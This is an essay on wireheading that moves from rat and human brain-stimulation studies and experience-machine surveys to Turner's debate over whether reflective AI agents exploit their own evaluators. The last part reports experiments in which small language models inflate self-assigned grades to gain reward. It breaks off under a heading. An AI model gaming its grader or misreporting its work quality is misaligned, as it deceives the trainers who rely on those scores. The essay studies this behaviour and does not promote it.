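In an article reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, the psychologist James Olds recalled that in 1953 he was at McGill University in Montreal, planning to study a part of the midbrain that controls sleep. He let a rat with an electrode in its brain wander around an open field and pressed a hand-held button to give it a quarter of a second of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had last received the current.

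Olds and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* explains that the rats kept pressing a lever when the only reward was a brief pulse to a brain region called the septal area. They learned to press about as readily as rats learn to work for natural rewards, and Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed thousands of times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*. In his 1956 article, Olds reported that some rats made more than 2,000 presses an hour for 24 hours, or about one every two seconds, which left no time for sleep.

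The effect of stimulation depends on where the electrode is. In one early experiment, researchers placed 76 electrodes at roughly random sites in rats' brains. Rats sought more stimulation from 36 of the electrodes and avoided it from 11.

Food becomes less attractive as an animal eats its fill, but direct stimulation of its dopamine neurons may stay attractive. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* found no effect of satiety in mice that pressed a lever for five seconds of laser light that activated these neurons. When researchers swapped the working lever with a dummy, the three mice tested switched levers to keep getting the light.

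A rat that presses a lever in a bare box gives up nothing, so to find out how much it values stimulation, an experimenter has to offer something else it needs. Olds reported that hungry rats often ignored food in favour of the current. In 1965 the psychologists Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for stimulation, with no food at other times. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. The short session sharpened the conflict, since a rat with food in reach all day could eat between bouts of pressing, but these rats still gave up food they needed to survive.

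Writers on AI later used the image to describe *wireheading*, in which a system obtains its reward signal directly. But a rat has no opinion about whether it should want the current, so its behaviour can't show whether a creature that has such opinions would approve of wanting it.

### What the patients said

The psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in the brains of patients in New Orleans and gave some of them buttons to press. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two of them. One said that stimulating his septal region felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm. He said he sometimes pressed the button frantically because he was trying to reach it, but he never did. The other patient's favourite button made him feel that he was about to remember something. This irritated him, but he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus. Heath concluded that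 patients will stimulate some brain regions frequently for reasons other than pleasure.

A later patient, known as B-19, pressed his button more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected it. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal. His case is poor evidence that an electrode can deliver bliss, though it became famous as proof. Heath was using the stimulation to try to change the man's homosexuality, and what we know of the patient's feelings comes through researchers who hoped for a particular result.

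Kent Berridge, whose work separates "wanting" from liking, doubts that such electrodes gave much pleasure. The current made B-19 want sex and want to press again, but didn't by itself satisfy either desire. In Berridge's view, each pulse may mainly have made him want the next one more. If he is right, these patients were more like the rat that kept returning to the rod that shocked it than like someone who chose bliss over ordinary life.

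The best-documented compulsive case raises the same doubt. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report's details. She got the strongest effect by running the device continuously at 75% of its maximum and adding short bursts at full power. She never reached orgasm, and the stimulation gave her episodes of rapid heartbeat. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She also developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial.

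She called the feeling "pleasant discomfort", according to *The Erotic Button*, a popular retelling of the case. At times she begged her family to take the device away, and they did, but they gave it back when she couldn't bear to be without it. By asking them to remove it, she was trying to restrict her own later choices, as the Philippine smokers did with their deposits. She had noticed the problem and objected to it, although writers often cite her as someone who gave up her life for a reward signal. She failed to stop despite objecting, so her case isn't evidence about people who don't mind.

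Another patient, a German man with severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, did ask for more stimulation. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts his case from "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins. Doctors had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, and they tried several voltages while he rated his mood. He felt happier with each increase, and at the highest setting the feeling was wonderful but a little too much. They settled on a moderate level. Before he went home, he asked them to turn it up because he wanted to be a bit happier in the coming weeks, but they refused.

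He had tried the maximum and didn't want it, so he was judging his own happiness by some further standard. His request also makes some sense because a feeling of well-being ought to track how well a person's life is going, and someone with severe anxiety usually feels far gloomier than his situation warrants. Raising his mood could have made it more accurate, up to a point. Synofzik and colleagues argue that the benefit comes in degrees, since a small change in the settings can turn a healthy good mood into a manic one. They found no convincing objection in principle to using such stimulation even in healthy people, though they thought the risks and costs ruled it out for now.

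Another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with her stimulator, although it had not reduced her symptoms. She may have valued the happiness it gave her. But she was also judging the treatment while in a mood it had produced, and we can't tell how much of her approval came from that mood.

### A machine for any experience

Very few people have had such electrodes, but anyone can say whether they would want something like them. In *The Experience Machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a person floating in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain. She would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, she enters for life and won't remember having done so. Nozick asks readers to assume that the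 machine works perfectly and that anyone else can have one too, so nobody needs them to stay outside.

Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and many philosophers took this refusal as proof that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. The machine would satisfy a person's sense that she has friends and achievements without giving her either, so someone who refuses it is refusing to exploit her own evaluators.

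However, people may refuse the machine because they dislike large changes. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, and then to choose between staying and leaving, The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. He told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

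*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) noted that De Brigard had only replaced one status quo with another. It asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine half far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017), Boris's life will be equally happy either way. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) went back to asking people about themselves, but told one group that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own.

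| Choice | Researcher | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine, or not | Weijers | 84% |
| Leave a machine for an undescribed real life | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave it to be a millionaire in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| Leave it for prison | De Brigard | 13% |
| For Boris, who was happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
| For Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 90% |
| Enter a machine, friends and family outside | Weijers | 58% |
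| Enter a machine, friends and family in their own | Weijers | 32% |

De Brigard's groups had at most about 24 students each, so the 13% who chose prison were three people. The difference between 54% and 50% is meaningless in groups that small. But the contrast with Nozick's original question is large, even if different students answered it.

### How much of the refusal is attachment to the present

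Weijers reached the Boris question in steps, so the fall of about 40 points from 84% can be divided among them. Removing distractions from Nozick's story accounted for 16 points, and asking participants about a stranger instead of themselves accounted for 12. The last 12 came from giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality, so that neither option was the status quo. An earlier version of that final comparison, with other students, also produced a gap of about 12 points.

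On these figures, attachment to the present state explains about a seventh of the refusals (12 of 84), or up to two-sevenths if, as seems likely, people also find it easier to accept change on a stranger's behalf. De Brigard's results give a similar answer. The drop from 84% to 54% is 30 points, but his question moves the status quo from reality to the machine, which should shift answers about twice as much as removing the status quo would. Removing it should therefore shift answers by about 15 points. This is only a rough check, because the two questions also differed in other ways.

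Many people refused for reasons that had nothing to do with reality or change. About a third of the students who turned down Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored his assumptions, for example that it might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. Guido Löhr tested philosophers for *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, and they did no better. One answered that a girlfriend would be sad. The results counted against the idea that philosophers' training protects them from such errors.

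Attachment to the present need not be a bias, either. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that a person who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone she knows and has to start again. Wanting to keep the people you love is reasonable. Weijers's 2019 results support this: the share choosing reality fell by 26 points when friends and family would no longer be there. About a third of those participants still chose reality, even though they would lose the real people either way and only the machine offered convincing copies.

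Rowland's result shows that these people aren't unusual in caring about reality, though most people give it less weight. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose the real one for Boris, and seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland offered no box for "equally good". The objection is fair, but participants also explained their answers, and only one of the 73 said reality made no difference. A more serious limit is that even a person who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should pick reality when pleasure is equal, in case he is wrong. So the result shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, and the other rows of the table suggest that for many people a large gain in pleasure outweighs it.

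People are also more willing to exploit their feelings than to replace their surroundings. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants would enter an experience machine but 53% would take an "experience pill". The pill makes a person feel good whatever happens but leaves her in the real world with her perceptions intact, so it is closer to the electrode than Nozick's tank is.

Someone who understands what the machine does and agrees in advance to enter it values the state itself. The best examples are the 16% who accepted Nozick's offer in Weijers's survey and those who would take the pill. The people who would stay in De Brigard's machine are harder to interpret. Some may value pleasant experience, but others may have imagined judging by the standards of the only life they had known, in which the friends in the machine are their friends. A user of Nozick's machine may approve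 when she enters, but once she has forgotten entering, she has no complaint only because she doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

All of these answers are hypothetical, so the people giving them face no consequences. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) instead looks at people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Their choices are real, but their situation only loosely resembles Nozick's tank, because they know the world is artificial and the people they meet there are real.

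### Bias in other people

Failing to notice is much more common with beliefs. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people thought themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Psychologists call this tendency the *bias blind spot*. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading a description of that very bias. In the last study, people considered a partner's self-serving explanation of a test result biased but their own equally self-serving explanation sound.

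People who approve of a belief only because they think they reached it fairly are not endorsing self-deception, and they would presumably object if they could see what they had done. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) found an exception. The study asked 347 American adults about claims such as "God exists", "people have free will" and "genetically modified foods are safe to eat". Participants said whether they believed each claim and which way their evidence pointed. One group, for example, estimated how likely a perfectly logical listener would think the claim was after hearing everything the participant knew. Participants also rated whether believing the claim would make them a better or more useful person, and whether it would make their own life easier.

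When people thought their evidence favoured a claim, they believed it 90% of the time. When they didn't, they believed it only 17% of the time, but this rose to 43% for the fifth of claims that they considered most morally valuable to believe, and they generally felt justified. Some of these people thought the evidence was evenly balanced rather than against the claim, but they still knowingly went beyond it.

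Once Cusimano and Lombrozo accounted for moral value, the convenience of a belief no longer helped predict whether people held it. So people may let themselves believe something because it is morally good to believe, but seldom because it is comforting.

A second experiment tested whether people can recognise bias as it happens, which these answers don't show. It used two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants, which had similar methods. One found that members of ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. Each of the 1,070 participants read about one study, learned either its results or only its aims, and then rated its quality on a 7-point scale.

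Those who learned that the first study had found a racial difference rated it 3.49, compared with 3.84 among those who knew only its aims. Learning the other study's result did not change its ratings. Ordinary scepticism probably doesn't explain the lower rating, because people in a pilot survey had, if anything, expected a difference. The participants also knew that their concerns had affected their judgement. Asked how far a concern about disrespect had influenced them, those who had read the unwelcome result gave an average of 4.24 out of 7, higher than the other groups. They did not report more of an equivalent concern about sex, which was irrelevant to the results, so they weren't just claiming any bias that sounded admirable.

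Across all groups, 74% said the concern had influenced them by the right amount. This is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, since the 74% includes people who said the concern had hardly influenced them. But the group that admitted more influence was no more likely to regret it.

A third experiment, with 700 people, compared the bias people saw in themselves with the bias they saw in others. On average they rated other participants' bias at 4.48 and their own at 3.77, which is the usual blind spot. But those who had read about a racial difference and declined to believe in it rated themselves and others almost equally, at a little over 4.5.

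An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, found that people sometimes think others *ought* to hold a morally good belief that the evidence doesn't support. In PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, Cusimano cautioned that thinking it's right to believe this way is different from doing it. In the later experiments, people did believe this way and approved of it.

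They do not seem to want the feeling of conviction for its own sake, though. Someone who resists an insulting generalisation is trying to treat other people decently, which she thinks matters alongside truth. She could deny that truth is the only aim of her beliefs. She could also value truth just as much and still require stronger evidence for a claim that would do more harm if it were false. Her reasons are quite different from those of a man who believes he is solvent because it helps him sleep.

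### Asking again

One way to find out why a person doesn't object is to change what he knows or the state he is in, then ask again. If he hasn't noticed, telling him should make him object, though Pronin's participants show that a general description of a bias may not be enough. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants already knew about their bias, so telling them should change little.

When a person's standards have changed, we need to compare what he thought before with what he thinks now. Doctors can do this unusually directly with an electrode, because they can switch off the current and ask again. If the man who wanted to be happier withdrew his request with the stimulator off, the request would look like a product of the stimulation. But switching off the stimulator might also bring back the anxiety it was implanted to treat, and there is no obvious reason to trust his judgement more in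 that state.

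## The argument about AI agents

Alex Turner works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In 2022 he argued in three essays that an AI agent able to think about its own thinking will avoid fooling its own evaluator. Several steps of the argument rely on claims about people.

### A mother and two kinds of child

In the first essay, *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) imagine a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and can choose what he will care about. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well, while *evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well.

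Evaluation-child uses a mental model of his mother to rate his plans for the day, and picks the plan with the highest rating. While he is young, he behaves much like value-child. Later he works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they involve the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time near the gym. When he is cleverer still, he finds that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The symbols are an *adversarial input*, which is an input that gets a far higher score than it deserves. Value-child has no reason to look for such inputs, because he drops any plan that he predicts will lead to him not working hard.

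Turner calls evaluation-child a *grader-optimizer*. Some readers took the term more broadly than he meant, so in December 2022 he added a definition: a grader-optimizer is an agent whose main or only aim is a high output from some evaluator of plans, or grader. A man would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. Thinking of five things to do with his brother and picking the one that sounds most fun would not make him one.

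Whether an agent is a grader-optimizer depends on what it pursues, not on how it was trained. A child praised for reading may come to love books rather than praise, and Turner thinks that rewarding an AI need not produce an AI that pursues rewards. A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with anything in the world. Evaluation-child, for example, exploits his mental model of his mother without doing anything to his real mother.

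Turner holds that people are not grader-optimizers, though he can imagine exceptions. The second essay describes two versions of a man called Bill. The first finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone, and thinks about how to get them back. The second wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and has studied neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Turner counts only the second Bill as a grader-optimizer.

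### From children to diamonds

The third essay applies this to an AI agent that wants to make diamonds. The agent could improve its manufacturing method, or it could search through every plan it can imagine and carry out whichever seems likely to yield the most diamonds. In some of those plans, the agent imagines a hostile superintelligence in such detail that the imagined mind talks it into something foolish. The agent can predict that such a search would lead it into a mistake and produce few diamonds, so it works on its method instead. Turner concludes that smart, reflective agents will avoid duping their own evaluators "for the same reasons you want to avoid doing that to yourself".

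Value-child does something similar on his way into school. His friends are discussing a video game. He predicts that he will daydream about it through his maths lesson if he stays, so he finds an excuse to walk away.

The argument has five premises:

1. An agent can care about something in the world without mainly pursuing a high score from its own evaluator. *This rests on people*, whom Turner cites as agents of this kind.
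2. A reflective agent can predict which ways of thinking would lead it to overrate a plan. *This rests partly on people*, who can judge, for example, whether five more minutes of thought would improve a piece of writing.
3. By the agent's present values, being fooled is bad, because it leads to less of what the agent values. *This is mostly a matter of logic*, though Turner expects readers to recognise the attitude in themselves.
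4. The agent acts on this judgement and steers its thinking elsewhere. *This rests on people*, since Turner's evidence is that effective reflective agents already exist.
5. The remaining mistakes are fairly small, because the agent considers only a few plans and most of them are sensible. *This rests on people*. Turner usually considers three plans at most, and does not expect to die from misjudging one.

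If all five hold, designers need an agent that cares about the right thing. They do not need an evaluator that gives the right score to every plan a superintelligence could think of, and Turner considers building one hopeless.

### Replies to Turner

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked by whose standard an agent counts as fooled. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and builds an agent that also wants them, but the agent's idea of a diamond is slightly different. The agent then finds an easy way to make things that only it would call diamonds. The designer would see this as an exploit, but the agent would see it as a clever new method and, on reflection, would have no reason to stop. Byrnes thought Turner's account seemed free of conflict only because it left out the designer.

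Turner had answered a similar objection with an analogy. If he likes latte and his child likes mocha, the child isn't searching for drinks that exploit the difference. Likewise, an AI that wanted paperclips would be terrible for people because it would use up what they need, without ever looking for plans that people overrate. After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and pointed to the December definition. The distinction is fair, but Byrnes's point limits how much the argument can help a designer, because an agent that protects its idea of a diamond also protects any mistake in that idea.

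Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned whether ordinary thinking is as safe as Turner supposed. In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Dai pointed out that people quite often fall for scams, join cults or invent crazy ideologies, even though they consider few plans. Turner replied that in most of these cases someone else had done the optimizing. Dai answered that many strange religions and philosophies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. Turner agreed that this was a reason to think dangerous thoughts are more common than he had supposed.

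Dai also argued that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also one that fools him. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in a thousand is disastrous but looks wonderful. Someone who considers three plans has a 0.3% chance of encountering such a plan, and someone who considers a thousand has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If reflection lets an agent avoid 99% of these plans, the risk from considering a thousand falls to about 1%, but it is 63% again at a hundred thousand. Dai suspects that an AI as capable as a human society would need to search as much as a society does.

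Turner answered that someone who searches widely is still not a grader-optimizer. If he were offered the plan he would rate highest of all possible plans, he would not particularly want to carry it out. This is a useful test of motive, but it doesn't reduce the 63%.

Other readers of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued over whether ordinary planning is a search for high scores at all. One suggested that the brain starts with plausible plans and nudges them towards the goal. Another replied that this is roughly equivalent to maximising a score minus a penalty for unusual plans. On that view, the chance of choosing a plan is proportional to

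(how readily the plan normally comes to mind) × exp(score/λ),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a sensible plan scores 10, and a plan that fools the evaluator scores 30 but comes to mind only a millionth as readily. If λ is 2, the agent chooses the bad plan about 2% of the time. If λ is 1, it does so 99.8% of the time. Familiar plans can therefore protect an agent well, but the protection disappears quickly as the score gains more influence.

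A commenter on *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* argues that an agent sometimes can't copy existing behaviour or learn through much trial and error, so it has to imagine outcomes and choose among them using what it has learned about which are good.

Vivek Hebbar tried to explain what it would mean for an agent to distrust its own evaluator. Hebbar supposed that the agent is loyal to an ideal standard that its evaluator only approximates, because if the evaluator defined what the agent wanted, the highest-rated plan would be the best one and the agent could not be fooled. When the agent considers searching all possible plans for the one with the highest score, it can work out that this plan will probably do badly by the ideal standard, and so give the search a low rating. It can also replace its evaluator with one it judges to be a closer approximation.

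Dai found this tempting but could not say what his own ideal was, or what he had been approximating before he thought about the question. Another reader suggested comparing how good a plan looks beforehand with how good it seems afterwards, as when someone expects to like coffee and finds it disgusting. Turner sees no need for an ideal. He thinks a person's values are just many learned influences on decisions, which he calls *shards*. An agent that values diamonds avoids being fooled because it predicts that being fooled would lead to fewer diamonds. This works for diamonds because the agent can count them later. It is harder to apply to a value such as living well, because the later judgement may be as unreliable as the earlier one.

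### How to produce value-child

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked how the mother would produce value-child. She might instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and enrols in ever harder courses while his grades get worse. A designer could similarly reward an AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, and the AI might then learn to value pictures. To prevent this, the designer has to judge the AI's behaviour accurately during training, so the difficulty that Turner hoped to avoid arises earlier.

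Turner replied that values need not be perfect. Someone who loves candy might stop salivating at the mention of it and still love it. Shah accepted this, but the agent in his example has a different fault. It has a complete, working value for the wrong thing, and it will use all its intelligence to pursue that thing.

Shah also doubted that the two kinds of agent differ as much as Turner claimed. An agent that makes diamonds might save energy by allowing a few impurities. Even a 0.001% saving is large across many factories, so the agent has to consider how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one. Its search for efficiency is also, in effect, a search for weak points in its idea of a diamond. Turner answered that this agent may stumble on an error but wants to avoid it, whereas a grader-optimizer seeks errors out. Shah replied that any agent able to reflect will guard whatever it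 cares about. Even the Bill who only wants to believe that he has diamonds might refuse electrodes in his brain, for fear that the person who felt satisfied afterwards would not be him.

Turner had also written a short program to illustrate how a diamond maker might plan. It starts with no plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and accepts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds. Shah thought this looked like a grader-optimizer, since it only searches for higher scores. Turner's best answer was that the program judges a plan by how many diamonds it predicts the plan will produce, while a grader-optimizer would judge it by what it predicts its diamond-evaluator will report. A plan to trick the evaluator would score well only on the second prediction. He added that training would have rewarded the two agents for different things, so they would generate different plans.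 But he admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line, and Shah pointed out that both predictions come from a model that can be wrong.

Turner's distinction holds in clear cases. A man who wants diamonds and a man who wants to believe he has them will behave differently if someone offers them the belief without the diamonds. It is much less clear that building an agent that wants diamonds would be easier than building a grader good enough for an agent that wants high grades.

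### Ice cream and the designer's target

Superstimuli also appear in a different argument about AI, which is easy to confuse with Turner's. In a 2007 essay on superstimuli, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that a candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that training an AI is as unpredictable as natural selection, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food and produced people who love ice cream and put sucralose in their drinks. On their account, designers who reward one thing get an agent that pursues something else, related to it in ways nobody foresaw.

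That argument concerns the designer's target, whereas Turner's claim concerns the agent's own. If we treat natural selection as the designer of taste, its target was nutrition, and a person drinking diet cola misses that target without minding. A woman who loves ice cream also misses it whenever she eats more than is good for her, but she isn't fooled about ice cream, and she would complain if a shop sold her frozen vegetable fat under that name.

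Both arguments could be right, which would be worse for designers than either alone, because an agent that had acquired the AI equivalent of a taste for sweetener would try to preserve it. But the comparison with evolution also has a weakness. People who train an AI can test it and change what they reward, whereas natural selection could not correct a taste for sweetness before the creature encountered factory-made sweets. Testing helps only if it reveals what the agent values, and a taste for sweetness would have passed every test as long as sweet things were nourishing.

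### Testing the premises against people

Most people care about more than their scores. When two lives were equally happy, nearly everyone in Rowland's study chose the real one for a stranger. Turner's test is to offer someone the top score, and the patient who could have had his electrode at its highest setting passes it, because he did not want it there. But about half of the people in one survey would take a pill that made them feel good whatever happened, and someone who first takes heroin for euphoria is after the feeling itself. Few of these people have a high score as their main goal in life, so Turner's definition excludes most of them. It therefore doesn't capture how a person can act like a grader-optimizer towards one evaluator for an evening.

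People can predict some of their own errors but not others. Smokers avoid places that make them want to smoke, and phone users correctly predicted that a few weeks of payments would reduce their use even after the payments ended. But people who had looked at the answers to a test did not foresee that their score would mislead them, and most people think they are less biased than others. Foreseeing a craving also doesn't weaken it, and Turner's argument depends on the agent being able to act on what it foresees.

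An agent can also escape a bad score without fooling its evaluator. Ellen, the student who ignores the email about her grades, keeps the evidence away from her judgement rather than convincing herself that the email is good news. Someone who watches a whole series in one sitting to avoid thinking about his tax return does much the same. He knows how he would judge the evening, so he avoids judging it. Reflection protects an agent from this only if something makes the agent reflect.

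Turner expects agents to avoid fooling themselves whatever their values, but this is too strong for agents with values like ours. In the economists' model, an agent that values only diamonds does best with accurate beliefs, because it gets no comfort from confidence. An agent that cares even slightly about feeling confident does better with slightly distorted beliefs. If von Hippel and Trivers are right that self-deception helps people persuade others, even a diamond maker might benefit from it if it had to win over investors.

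Shah noted that the claim that people consider only a few sensible plans does not account for where those plans come from. A food company has already searched for and selected the products a shopper sees, and past rewards similarly select the plans that occur to a person. A smoker thinks of a cigarette on a bad afternoon because cigarettes brought relief on earlier ones. The resulting mistakes can be large, as deaths from smoking show.

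Turner accepts that one part of a mind can mislead another. In his example, someone who wants a golden laptop for its luxury dwells on how buying it will stimulate the economy, which wins over their desire to help people. He recognises this as motivated reasoning and expects it to disappear once an agent is smart enough to negotiate a settlement among its values. Human behaviour gives little support for this hope, since cleverness can make motivated reasoning worse. But people also have no reliable way to enforce such a settlement, and an AI that could redesign itself might have one.

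### Whether addiction refutes the claim

Addicts are reflective agents who damage their own lives through a misleading evaluator, so they look like a direct counterexample. Turner responds to such cases by saying that people can certainly fall for bad plans, but intelligent people want to avoid doing so. A reader, tailcalled, had asked whether value-child might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him work harder, and die after asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that he might, but the boy would have made this terrible mistake without seeking it out.

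Most of the evidence on addiction supports the claim if it is only about what people want. Most smokers regret starting, and the woman who stimulated her thalamus all day begged her family to take the device away. The claim would be weaker if addiction usually made people stop objecting to their own behavior.

Compulsive drug use also fits Turner's account of motivation quite well. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for a dose they could not feel were following a learned influence rather than maximising any score they could notice. Turner thinks values in general work through such influences, which he calls shards. Addiction at this stage looks more like one shard having too much power over behaviour than like grader-optimization.

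People who object to their own behavior can still find it hard to stop. Most of the Philippine smokers who staked money on quitting lost it, and the woman with the electrode took her device back. An agent that wants to avoid the plans that fool it is safe only if it succeeds, and people can want to stop for decades without succeeding.

One of Turner's own examples suggests when an agent will succeed. He describes a kind man who becomes violent whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If the man knows this and isn't already there, he will stay away. The American soldiers who recovered from heroin addiction after Vietnam had also left the place where they were addicted. An AI agent's reflection would likewise protect it best if the agent foresaw a harmful influence before that influence took control.

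### Where people and AI agents differ

In humans, "wanting" is separate from liking, and both are separate from considered judgement, because of how the brain is built. An AI need not have these divisions, but it may have others. For example, one part might propose plans and another rate them. Turner himself expects a trained agent to contain many shards that control its behaviour in different situations.

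People and AIs also learn differently. A smoker's cravings build up over thousands of cigarettes, and old cues can still trigger them years after he quits. An AI whose internal settings stay fixed after training can't become addicted in this way during a task. During training, however, it may change much faster than a person does. It may also have no record of its earlier judgement to compare with the new one, whereas a person can often remember what he used to think.

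People also have little power to change their basic drives. Semaglutide weakens appetite, but nobody can delete a craving. An AI able to alter its own code or choose its own training might remove an influence it objected to. But if that influence were controlling its choices at the time, it could remove the objection instead. An AI like Frankfurt's willing addict might be able to make sure its craving never faded.

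Finally, much of the search for human weaknesses is done by other people, such as companies that test recipes and dealers who sell purer drugs. Turner is right that a mind left to itself would meet fewer traps. A diamond-making agent alone in a sealed factory would be safer in this respect than any shopper, but an agent that reads messages from strangers would not be. If thousands of identical copies of that agent were at work, anyone who found a way to fool one could fool them all.

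## Experiments on AI systems that can influence their own scores

Turner's agents are imaginary, but researchers can train real ones and see what they do when they can get a high score without doing good work. Most of these experiments use language models and *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores a model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the grader belongs to the trainers, a model that exploits it is more or less cheating in an exam, which is different from fooling itself. For each experiment, we therefore need to ask whose evaluator the model exploited.

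### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, start with a proof about an agent that can interfere with its own reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1, and that some other action always sets the measured reward to 1. If the agent gives each later reward γ times the weight of the one before, manipulating the measurement at every step is worth

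1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Working honestly for one step and then manipulating gives a total reward of at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r than the total from manipulating from the start. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 9.8 and 10. An agent that maximises its measured reward will therefore never do the honest work, however little it gains by avoiding it.

The proof assumes that manipulation stays available whatever the agent does. This was not true of the rats that starved while stimulating their brains, because their deaths ended the stimulation. The proof also applies only to an agent that already maximises measured reward, and it can't show whether training produces such an agent.

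Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news story in one sentence. In the first condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds.

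When Llama's own grades determined its reward, it soon gave its summaries about 0.95 out of 1, while their measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside the model. Its grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries, the largest gap of any task, and by 0.20 for film reviews.

However, models whose grades had no effect on the reward also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, so the incentive accounts for only about 0.37 of the excess. The 0.55 may itself come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, rather than from overconfidence. ROUGE scores a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. These models hardly overrated themselves on arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear.

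Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward, but a right answer earned nothing extra in this condition. It seems more likely that Mistral could already do some arithmetic and that training did not discourage right answers.

The model exploited the trainers' evaluator, because they had let the model do the grading. A model that learns to write "1" because "1" is rewarded is like an employee who fills in his own bonus form. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would have rated the same summaries highly if nothing had ever depended on the rating.

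*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment that comes closer to self-exploitation. Qwen3.5-2B, another small model, answered questions mostly about itself and then rated each answer from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Training compared 16 answers to the same question and favoured those with higher ratings, which pushed the model towards answers it would rate highly. It did not directly teach the model to rate more generously, because it rewarded the rating step only for naming a valid number. Across 60 runs, the results ranged from claims of human-like feelings to strings of hyphenated nonsense. In one run, the model learned to say that its answer was "a full Band 10/10".

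The model came to exploit its own evaluator without looking for a weakness, because training tried many answers and kept those that scored well. A child who samples many snacks drifts towards the sweet ones in much the same way. Qwen was also a poor judge before training. When Zhong asked it to rate its answers, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those numbers were 9.

### Is the score what a model is after?

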